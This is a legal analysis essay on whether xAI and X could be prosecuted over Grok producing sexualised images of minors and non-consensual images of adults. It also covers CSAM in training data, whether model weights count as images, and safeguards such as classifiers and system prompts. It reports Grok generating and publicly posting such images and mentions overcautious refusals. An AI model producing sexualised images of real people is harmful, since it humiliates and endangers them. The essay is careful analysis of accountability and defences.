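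Even if xAI was practically certain that Grok would eventually produce an illegal image, courts would probably not accept this as proof that it knowingly produced a particular one. A contractor who builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will eventually die, but we do not say that the contractor knowingly killed that worker. *X-Citement Video* also concerns what the defendant knew about the specific material, and the First Amendment gives sellers of speech some protection. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court feared that shops would sell only what they had time to inspect. xAI could make the same argument about pictures, though unlike a bookseller, it built the system that creates them.

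A more promising route for prosecutors is wilful blindness, which courts treat as a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A reckless person also knows of a serious risk and carries on, but doesn't necessarily avoid any information. A company that never installed software to detect CSAM might be reckless, while one that received warnings and then switched off its detection software so that nobody would see the alerts would look wilfully blind.

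The Virginia attorney general alleges that Musk's companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards". A criminal case would depend partly on which safeguards these were, who removed them and what that person expected to happen. Removing a filter on adult nudity to sell an adult product is not a step to avoid learning whether the model produces sexual images of children.

Some crimes require only recklessness. Just Security describes how Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, though the jury acquitted the company. It also describes how a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had received repeated warnings and there had been about 30 earlier incidents, so Just Security suggests that a developer who ignored similarly specific warnings might also face prosecution. But both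 were homicide cases, and the main federal CSAM offences require knowledge, so a prosecutor who proved only that xAI was reckless would lose.

### Before the reports, after them and after the fix

What prosecutors could show about the company's knowledge depends on the date of the picture.

For the period before the last days of December 2025, the evidence mostly shows that the company foresaw the risk in general terms. According to Pfefferkorn's *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, users had been digitally undressing women with Grok for months, and Musk announced the new editing feature on Christmas Eve. The company's own usage policy prohibited the sexualisation of children. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that such a ban does not protect a provider and can count against it, as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The ban does show foresight, but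 it is weak evidence of acceptance, because a careful company would write the same ban.

The picture of the two girls that prompted Grok's "apology" dates from 28 December. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* reports that a user claimed to have spent days alerting xAI to the problem without getting an answer. By 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) had reported that Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing and that the images had since been removed. If X's staff removed them, someone there had seen what Grok could produce. On 3 January X promised to act against illegal content, including CSAM, and on 5 January Ofcom said it had urgently contacted X and xAI.

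From about 3 January, the company could hardly deny knowing of the problem in general. A prosecutor's case would be strongest for the days between then and the first restrictions. The prosecutor would look for internal messages showing that somebody understood that the output included sexually explicit images of children and still decided to leave the feature running. The public evidence doesn't establish this. Musk reacted to some of the undressing pictures with laughing emojis, which suggests that he was relaxed about pictures of adults in bikinis but is little evidence of what he knew about the images of children. Tech Policy Press notes that xAI's reply to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies", was automatic, so it doesn't show that anybody had read the question.

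Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors. That may well have been true, but it would be only a partial defence, since an image can meet the American or English definition of illegal material without nudity.

Criminal liability is harder to judge for the period after X announced its fix. Echo Live's *Government 'kicking the can' to Brussels over X issues, TD claims* reports that X assured Irish officials in writing that it had switched the function off "globally" on 20 January. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, then told a committee that the function still worked in other countries, and for Irish users who connected through one of them. Reuters reporters also obtained sexualised pictures after the fix. By February, therefore, the company had good reason to know that its safeguards were failing, which made knowledge easier to prove. Intent probably became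 harder to prove, because X had at least installed safeguards, and a developer whose filter fails looks less like a willing participant than one that has no filter.

One allegation weakens the company's position even in this later period. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the expanded class action claims that a man used Grok to generate 7,000 explicit images of his stepdaughter from a photograph taken when she was 11, and that Grok did not flag any of this. If that is true, the company was missing very obvious cases, but wilful blindness would require that it had arranged to miss them.

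### Helping the user to commit the offence

If the user makes the picture, the company might still be guilty of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone commit a crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said this requires an affirmative act that furthers the offence and an intent to facilitate it. Rosemond had taken part in a drug deal during which somebody fired a gun. The Court held that he could be guilty of aiding the gun offence only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away.

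xAI clearly performs an affirmative act when its servers generate the picture. Intent is harder. In *Rosemond* the Court said that active participation in a crime with full knowledge of the circumstances shows the necessary intent, but in a footnote it left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. A developer that keeps a popular tool running despite knowing that some customers commit crimes with it is in much the same position as the shop owner, except that it usually knows less about the individual customer.

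A civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), suggests that the Supreme Court would be cautious about finding a developer guilty of aiding and abetting. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and they had merely offered the group the same service they offered everybody else. xAI also offers Grok to everybody, but Grok generates the illegal image itself, whereas Twitter did not help to plan or carry out the attack. *Taamneh* therefore protects X as a host better than it protects xAI as a developer.

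Just Security compares two prosecutions to show what intent looks like in a business. At Backpage, a classified-ads site, prosecutors presented evidence that staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to hide what they were selling, coached advertisers on getting past moderation and capped the number of child-exploitation reports. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more people. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The government dropped that case four days into the trial.

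On the public evidence, xAI falls between FedEx and Backpage, and is closer to FedEx on CSAM. It built and advertised a mode for sexual content, the kind of deliberate business choice that hurt Backpage's owners. But adult nudity is mostly legal, so that choice shows an intent to sell pornography, not to help people make CSAM. Messages showing that managers valued customers who wanted CSAM would completely change this assessment.

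Federal prosecutors do not seem eager to test whether a developer can be guilty. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools "with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software but described the law as technology-neutral. In January the department told Axios that it would "aggressively prosecute any producer or possessor of CSAM", but did not say whether a company could be the producer. FIRE thinks that operators who knowingly give substantial assistance might be liable. Section 230, which shields online services from many civil claims, does not bar federal prosecutions.

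English law is more favourable to prosecutors. An accomplice must intend to assist and must know the facts that make the conduct criminal, and the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foresight of a crime is only evidence of intent. But indifference is not a defence. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a driver that his lorry was overloaded, then gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence. One judge added that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit, which is close to the question left open in *Rosemond*.

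The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence to encourage or assist crime. Under section 45, a defendant commits this offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime, believing that somebody will commit the crime and that what the defendant does will assist it. The defendant does not need to want the crime to happen. A company abroad can be guilty if it believes that the crime might take place in England or Wales. The Act gives a defence to anyone who behaved reasonably, and a developer of a general-purpose tool would rely on it. That defence would have been much weaker for xAI on 8 January than on 24 December. Of the American and English offences considered here, this one seems to fit xAI's conduct best, although prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that believing some unknown user will commit a crime is specific enough.

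German law requires even less. Conditional intent is enough, meaning that the defendant recognised a possible result and accepted it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that weak or outdated moderation can be evidence of such acceptance, and that naming nudity as one of a model's purposes can help to prove intent. When the provider hosts the model, they would assess the safeguards afresh at every request, since the provider could have improved them at any time. Grok looks vulnerable on these criteria because of its adult mode, its public posting and its week of delay, though no German court has endorsed them.

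### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes its employees' knowledge and intent to it. American federal law does this broadly. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a corporation has been criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If one moderator or engineer had the necessary knowledge, that could be enough to show that the developer had it. Some courts have gone further and combined what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

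In England, prosecutors traditionally had to prove that someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will" had the guilty knowledge. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that the manager of one supermarket did not qualify. Large companies benefit from this rule because their directors seldom know the details. In 2023 Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes such as fraud, making an organisation guilty when a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, which was before Parliament during the Grok surge, contained a clause extending the senior-manager rule to every offence. The extension cannot apply to earlier conduct, so for the December and January pictures prosecutors would have to prove that a directing mind had the guilty knowledge.

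Prosecutors might have less trouble than usual proving that an executive knew about the images. Musk controlled the company and, unlike most executives, left a public record by commenting on them while Grok was generating them.

Officers can also be personally liable. Section 3 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty if the company committed an offence with that person's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The company must be guilty first, so prosecutors must still prove the mental element of its offence, but an officer who merely failed to pay attention can then be convicted too. In Germany only individuals can commit crimes, so prosecutors would have to charge whoever was legally responsible for the company.

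### The argument for prosecuting X in Ireland

X runs its European business through a company in Dublin, and some of the most detailed arguments for a prosecution have come from Ireland. Conor O'Mahony, dean of the law school at University College Cork, argues in the Irish Examiner's *Grok AI scandal* that no new law is needed. Section 5 of the Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998 punishes anyone who knowingly produces or distributes child pornography, or who "knowingly causes or facilitates" those activities. Under Section 9, companies can also commit the offence. O'Mahony concludes that any company whose technology people use to create such images can be prosecuted, and that its managers risk up to 14 years in prison.

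Facilitation is the best part of this argument. It avoids the question of who made the picture, because the user can be the producer and the company the facilitator. The word also does not obviously require the company to want the crime to succeed. The full phrase in the Law Reform Commission's official consolidated text of the *Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998* is "encourages, knowingly causes or facilitates". A prosecutor might argue that "knowingly" applies only to "causes", but courts tend to read serious offences as requiring knowledge, and O'Mahony does not suggest otherwise.

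*Barry Ward's Letter about Grok/AI*, by telescoper, reproduces a criminal complaint by Ward, a barrister and member of the Irish parliament. Ward accuses X or Grok of producing, distributing and possessing child pornography, and also of selling it, because the company had put image generation behind a paywall. The sale charge is ingenious, but subscribers pay for access to a tool, not for a particular picture. For the possession charge, Ward assumes that the material "must be stored" on the company's servers with its knowledge, which an investigation would have to establish.

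Mick Moran, a former police officer who runs Ireland's hotline for reporting CSAM, doubts that the case would get as far as these questions. In The Irish Times' *Grok images of children are probably not prosecutable* (2026), he says that a picture of a child in underwear is not child pornography under the 1998 Act, even if an abuser made it for a sexual purpose. The article quotes an outdated definition, which requires the genital or anal region to be the picture's "dominant characteristic". Since March 2017 the Act has covered any picture that shows the region for a sexual purpose, even if the region is not the main feature.

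Even with the change, the case over the bikini pictures fails, because the bikinis cover the region in question. Moran is probably right about most of what the public account posted. But what AI Forensics found on Grok's app and website casts doubt on Moran's further claim that no mainstream AI platform will generate CSAM as Irish law defines it. *Bad robot* (Daly, 2026) adds that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks CSAM, found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to have been made with Grok.

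O'Mahony's argument therefore applies to fewer pictures than the article implies, and only if prosecutors can prove knowledge. Section 9 does not remove that requirement because, like its English counterpart, it makes negligent officers liable only if the company itself has committed the offence. Prosecutors would also have to decide which company to charge. The Dublin firm operates the platform, while xAI, an American business, developed the model and presumably knew most about its failures.

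Irish prosecutors would find the required mental state much easier to prove for pictures of adults than for CSAM, where they must show knowledge. The Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020, known as Coco's Law, forbids distributing an intimate image without consent if the distributor intends harm or, as Daly explains, is reckless about causing it. The Act counts pictures of someone's underwear as intimate images. The @Grok account published many pictures of women in underwear beneath the women's own posts, and by early January the company knew that the women were objecting, which would help to show recklessness. The main uncertainty is whether the company "distributes" a picture when its account posts automatically, though the case that it does seems good.

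Irish police officers told the Irish Examiner, in *Calls grow to ban AI 'nudify' tools*, that they could investigate only a specific complaint about a user creating CSAM, and that the technology was a matter for regulators. This is hard to reconcile with an Act that punishes facilitation and provides for corporate offenders. Irish Legal News' *New analysis of powers to tackle illegal online content* reports that two civil-liberties groups, which had asked the police to investigate X, thought companies as well as individuals could be criminally liable. Ireland's communications minister treated the matter as one of individual responsibility, while the junior minister for AI said that X was breaking Irish law.

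### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On 14 July 2026, xAI acted on its view of who is responsible by suing a Grok user, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

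xAI alleges that Harwood broke its terms of service by uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children and having Grok sexualise them. Maruf of CNN reports that the complaint mentions multiple accounts and "misleading" prompts. The company wants damages and a permanent ban on Harwood's use of Grok. It also describes its enforcement record, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), in *AI公司罕见起诉用户* (2026): in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

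These figures help the company to argue that it does not want such customers. They also show that it can recognise suspected CSAM in large quantities, at least afterwards, which makes it harder to plead ignorance of the general problem. xAI's complaint is also awkward for the company because it alleges that Harwood's misuse ran from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026, which means it continued for five weeks after the January block (Engadget, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

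xAI's suit against Harwood can't settle who is criminally responsible, because it is a contract claim and even a complete victory would establish only that Harwood broke the company's rules. A user's guilt does not clear the developer, since two parties can commit the same offence or one can assist the other. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) objects that Musk had promoted the trend of undressing people in pictures. That is a reasonable criticism of the company's conduct, but encouraging bikini pictures falls short of assisting in the offences Harwood faces.

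No prosecutor appears to have charged xAI, or any other developer of a general-purpose image model, over pictures that users generated. The American cases against the company are civil. France is conducting a criminal investigation, and police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

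## Is it a crime to train a model on abuse images?

A developer could also have broken the law before any user made a request, while it was collecting pictures to train its model. Neither US federal law nor English law seems to have an offence of training on CSAM as such. Prosecutors would have to use the older offences of possessing, receiving or making the images, and show that the developer had illegal pictures on its computers and knew enough about them.

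Grok's output is weak evidence that xAI held abuse images, because a model can generate CSAM even if its training data contained none.

### How a model combines what it has learned

During training, a model processes captioned pictures and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. It learns what a dog looks like from some pictures and what a skateboard looks like from others, and can then generate a picture of a dog on a skateboard.

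*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) splits the American definition of CSAM into two concepts: a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model can learn the first from family photographs and the second from legal adult pornography, then combine them. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to remove CSAM and to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

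For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers tested a harmless substitute, children wearing glasses. They trained models on data after software had removed most of the pictures of children, but a user still needed at most 12 prompts to have a high chance of getting a picture of a child wearing glasses. The experiment shows that a model needs few pictures of children in its training data to generate them, although it does not directly measure how easily a model combines children with sexual content.

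Grok's editing tool needed even less, because when a user uploads a photograph of a real child, the model has to add only the body or the clothing.

The Stanford study of the LAION-5B dataset, quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, says that CSAM in the training data probably influences a model's output to some extent. It says repeated copies of an image are a particular problem because they reinforce the likeness of specific victims.

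### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, is a list of more than five billion captioned pictures from the public web. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset contains links to the pictures rather than copies, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the list included links to hundreds of known abuse images. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, concentrated on entries that LAION's own software had marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, he sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash,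 and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for the pictures that a model rated most similar to the confirmed ones, to find images that were not yet in any database. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the abuse images themselves.

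The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed images make up about one in 5.8 million entries, but possession laws set no minimum proportion. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined more than 32 million entries, just over half a percent of the dataset, and called their count "a significant undercount".

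LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset's entries with more than 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and with further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, and called this number an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead.

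The limit applies only to material that those organisations already knew about. LAION also matched files using a type of hash that changes completely if somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so it could have missed altered copies. And a link that was dead in 2024 may have worked when a developer downloaded the picture in 2022. LAION's count is therefore a poor guide to how many illegal images any particular developer held.

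### Amazon's reports

Large companies have since found suspected abuse images in their training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025. Amazon had compared the data with hashes of known CSAM and said it removed the matches before training. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had also found and reported suspected CSAM in training data. Meta said it searches for such material but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data.

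Amazon's number is hard to interpret because the company deliberately set its software to flag doubtful matches, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon sent 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 through a form with a single "Generative AI" checkbox, and newspapers and politicians mistook them for reports of AI-generated images. All of the reports came from Amazon's scans of training data, and none were of AI-generated images.

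It is also hard to tell from a model's output what material its developer held. Amazon, for example, had collected a large amount of suspected CSAM, but said in January 2026 that it knew of no case in which its models had generated any.

### What is known about Grok's training data

xAI has published very little about the pictures it used. When it launched an image model called Aurora in December 2024, it said it had trained the model on "billions of examples from the internet", according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024). The company did not name the sources, and people may have been using a different model a year later. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on what they disclose, gave xAI zero for information about its use of customers' data in training.

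A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it on 29 December, just as the surge on X began, arguing that its datasets were trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). In March a judge let the state enforce the law while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). By July the case had reached a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute supported greater transparency in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). But the law requires only a high-level summary, which would be unlikely to reveal whether the data included particular illegal files.

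Two class actions try to fill the gap with allegations. In one, described in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the plaintiffs allege that xAI did not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had done so. The latter claim goes too far, because the lead plaintiff complains of a picture of herself in a bikini, and a model can learn about bikinis from holiday photographs and clothing advertisements.

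A survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed the other lawsuit in San Jose on 26 August 2026. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and then used Grok's output as further training material, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). Part of her argument, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, is that Grok's terms of service treat posts on X as training material, so Grok was probably trained on any CSAM posted there over the past year. This inference is plausible, but it assumes that xAI did not remove the material first.

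The lawsuit also alleges that well-known hashes of her images appear in Grok's deepfakes. A newly generated picture would not normally match the hash of an old photograph. If Grok's pictures do match, the model may have memorised the original, which would be strong evidence that it was in the training data. But a user could have uploaded the original and had Grok change it slightly, in which case the match would not be evidence about the training data. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, and nobody has publicly established whether its training data contained CSAM.

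### When does holding the images become a crime?

US federal law punishes anyone who "knowingly possesses" child pornography. A developer whose software copied billions of pictures without anybody looking at them can say it did not know what some of them showed. Once somebody finds the illegal images, that argument becomes much weaker.

The offence covers possession of a computer disk or other material that contains such an image. Prosecutors could therefore argue that a company needs to know only that its disk contains CSAM, not which of the five billion files are illegal. If courts accept this, possession would be easier to prove than producing a particular picture, which probably requires more than a general awareness of the risk. No court seems to have applied the offence to a training dataset.

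The statute has a defence for people who had fewer than three CSAM images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. The defence is of little use to a developer, because anyone who downloaded all of LAION-5B while the links worked would have had hundreds.

England is stricter about knowledge. In *R v Okoro* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew they had an image or group of images, but not that they knew what the images showed. A company that has deliberately downloaded a dataset clearly knows that it has the pictures. It would then have to prove one of three defences in the Criminal Justice Act 1988:

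- it had a legitimate reason for having the image;
- it had not seen the image and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was indecent;
- somebody sent it the image without being asked, and it did not keep the image for an unreasonable time.

The last defence does not suit a developer, because its software requests every file it downloads. A company that isolates suspected images in order to report and delete them could reasonably claim a legitimate reason. For a company that never checked, the question would be whether it had "cause to suspect". The Star quotes David Rust-Smith of Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, as saying that anyone who collects enough of the internet will get CSAM. The company could answer that the defence concerns suspicion about the particular photograph, not general suspicion about a dataset. That answer seems reasonable for a fresh collection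 of web pages, but much less so for an uncleaned copy of LAION-5B.

In England, downloading an image can also count as making it, which carries a higher maximum sentence than possession. But the offence requires knowledge, which is difficult to prove when software copies files in bulk.

Whether and when a developer was warned therefore matters in both countries. In July 2026 the lawyers suing xAI added Stability AI as a defendant, and Lieff Cabraser alleges that it trained early models on a dataset "known to contain CSAM". Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, 16 months before the Stanford study. However, 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of CSAM in their datasets as early as 2021. Stability AI had funded the development of LAION-5B, but that does not prove that its staff knew what LAION's leaders knew. Axios' *Child abuse images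 found in AI training data* (2023) says developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, also after the release. Stability AI says that it filtered the data before training.

In December 2023, LAION urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspected material. From August 2024, a developer could clean its old copy by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry missing from the new version. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison does not reveal which links lead to abuse images. A company that neither deleted nor cleaned its copy would find it hard to argue that it did not know about the material.

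The public evidence includes general warnings about web data but no specific warning about xAI's own data. A company is not automatically wilfully blind because it did not look for CSAM. It would be in a worse legal position if it had turned down a cheap scan because its lawyers feared the results than if it had never considered a scan.

### The duty to report

A developer that does look for CSAM may have to report what it finds. Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires an online service provider that learns of apparent child pornography to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The duty applies to providers of communication or remote computing services, which plainly include Amazon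 and X. It might not apply to a company that only trained models and offered no such service to the public.

The law expressly does not require providers to search for CSAM, so a company that never scans its training data has much less to report than one that does. Congress reduced the legal risk of searching by protecting providers from most civil claims and criminal charges that arise from making a report. This protection matters more to a developer than the defence for people with fewer than three images.

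The law also lets providers decide most of what goes in a report. NCMEC complained that Amazon's reports were useless because they did not say where the images came from, but Amazon was not legally required to include that. The same discretion may help xAI against an allegation by Jane Doe 4, whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make some 7,000 explicit images of her. Michigan Public (2026) notes that xAI had to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. According to Lieff Cabraser, xAI's report contained only the innocent original photograph, without the generated images or an IP address, and the company then ignored investigators' requests for weeks. If so, the report was nearly useless but not necessarily illegal.

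### Are the weights an illegal image?

A developer can delete its training images once the model is finished, but it still has the weights. If the weights counted as CSAM, anyone with a copy of the model might be committing an offence.

The wording of existing statutes gives prosecutors some basis for a case. US federal law defines a "visual depiction" to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image", and the English Protection of Children Act uses similar words for photographs and pseudo-photographs. Legislators wanted to cover ordinary image files, which, like a model, are stored as numbers and need software to produce a picture.

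Software always converts an image file into the same picture, whereas a model's output depends on the user's instruction and usually on random numbers, so the same weights can produce legal or illegal pictures. If the ability to generate an illegal picture were enough to make weights illegal to possess, many general-purpose image models would be illegal, including models whose developers had never held any CSAM. Courts are unlikely to read a possession offence so broadly, and a defendant would still have to know that the weights contained such an image.

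The weights are also too small to hold copies of everything in the training data. The original Stable Diffusion file was about 4 gigabytes, and its developers trained it on roughly 2 billion pictures:

4 billion bytes ÷ 2 billion pictures = 2 bytes per picture

Even a small compressed photograph takes up thousands of bytes. What the weights mostly store is patterns common to many pictures.

Image models occasionally memorise pictures from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. The model produced near-copies of about 100 of the originals. Some of the abuse images in LAION-5B also appeared more than once, so a model could conceivably have memorised one. That would be the strongest case for treating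 a model's weights as an illegal image, because a particular prompt would reliably reproduce a photograph of real abuse. However, investigators would have to generate the picture to prove that the model had memorised it.

Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, which is whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because its weights did not store them. Getty obtained permission to appeal. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a language model's weights did contain copies of song lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple prompts. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the test is whether the model can reproduce a specific work. On that test, a model might contain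 a copy of an abuse photograph if it had memorised the photograph, but would not if it only combined lawful concepts.

The British government asked Parliament for a separate offence covering models made or adapted to generate CSAM, instead of relying on the old definitions. The offence depends on the model's purpose rather than on whether its weights count as a picture.

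## Which safeguards could the developer have used, and may it lawfully test them?

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it will be a crime in the UK to make or adapt a program or service for creating CSAM. xAI built Grok for general use, and the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", according to the UK government's factsheet on the law, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But a general-purpose model can still generate CSAM if its safeguards are weak. Developers can add safeguards during training, when a user sends a request, and after the image is generated. They can also monitor for accounts that repeatedly request illegal images.

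### Training data, refusals and instructions

The experiment with children wearing glasses showed the limits of filtering pictures of children out of the training data. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Elissa Redmiles, who worked on the experiment, says the software had removed about 94% of those pictures. Filtering also has a drawback for ordinary users, because a model trained on few pictures of children is worse at drawing them for a birthday card or school poster.

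xAI had less room than most developers to use this safeguard. It sold adult nudity as a feature, so it presumably wanted sexual pictures in the data. It could have removed the children instead, but that would have done little for the editing tool, where the user's photograph supplies the child.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, or try to erase a concept from a finished model. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that erasure makes an unwanted picture less likely but doesn't rule it out. Retraining the model from scratch would be more reliable but, according to the paper, prohibitively expensive. Refusal training has a similar weakness, and an overly cautious model will refuse to brighten a parent's beach photograph.

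A system prompt is written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model, but the model does not follow it reliably. Rankin reports that Virginia alleges Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage, and put few restrictions on sexual content. Ars Technica reported in January that the instructions also told Grok not to help users who clearly intended to create CSAM.

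The instruction about "girl" has a sensible purpose, because people often use the word for adult women and refusing every request that contains it would block many lawful ones. The instruction is harder to defend for "teenage", because five of the seven teenage years come before 18. With either word, if the person's age is unclear, an image tool could check the photograph or decline the request, but an instruction to assume good intent makes it less likely to do either.

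### Checks on the request and the picture

Most developers use classifiers alongside the main model. These are separate, usually smaller models that sort text or pictures into categories such as "sexual" or "shows a child".

A classifier that reads the request takes little computing power and works before the model has generated anything. It should catch requests in plain words, which is how people were asking Grok to undress others at the turn of the year. But it can't tell from the words "Put her in a bikini" whether the photograph shows a woman of 30 or a girl of 13.

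To tell these apart, the developer has to check the photograph as well. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, even good age-estimation software was off by about three years on average. A developer that wants to block photos of nearly every 17-year-old therefore also has to block photos of many people in their early twenties.

Consent is even harder to determine, because it does not show in a picture. DiResta and Szóka point out that companies have to rely on people to report non-consensual images of themselves. X belongs to StopNCII, a scheme in which people submit hashes of their intimate pictures so that companies can block others from sharing them or altering them with AI. The scheme helps someone whose former partner has a nude photograph of them, but not the student whose picture in a bar was ordinary until strangers edited it.

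In January, the Washington State Attorney General and other attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content. Such a setting would protect people who knew about it and used it, but not someone whose picture another person had posted.

A developer can avoid having to judge age or consent by refusing to undress or sexualise anybody in an uploaded photograph. X announced roughly this rule for the @Grok account on 14 January. The rule also stops adults from making such pictures of themselves and swimwear shops from using the tool to dress their models. That drawback seems small, because inconveniencing those users is less harmful than wrongly approving a picture that could humiliate somebody in public.

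The developer can also run a classifier on the finished picture before anyone sees it. This catches nudity that the model adds when the request did not mention it. Such classifiers make errors. In Google's own tests, for example, ShieldGemma 2, a free image classifier that the company released in 2025, missed about 10% of sexually explicit pictures, and about 12% of the pictures it flagged as explicit were not explicit.

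Those figures are for sexual content in general, and comparable figures for CSAM are not available. Kale and colleagues explain that there is no public benchmark for testing CSAM classifiers, and that most organisations have no access to the illegal material they would need to train an accurate classifier. A classifier also detects only the kinds of content it was built to detect, so one built to detect nudity will not flag an image of someone in a bikini.

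The technology to recognise Grok's pictures existed in January. Bouchaud's study used Gemini, an ordinary commercial model, to sort them. xAI could have run a comparable check before its account posted each picture, which would have taken some computing power and caused a short delay.

### Known images, account limits and monitoring

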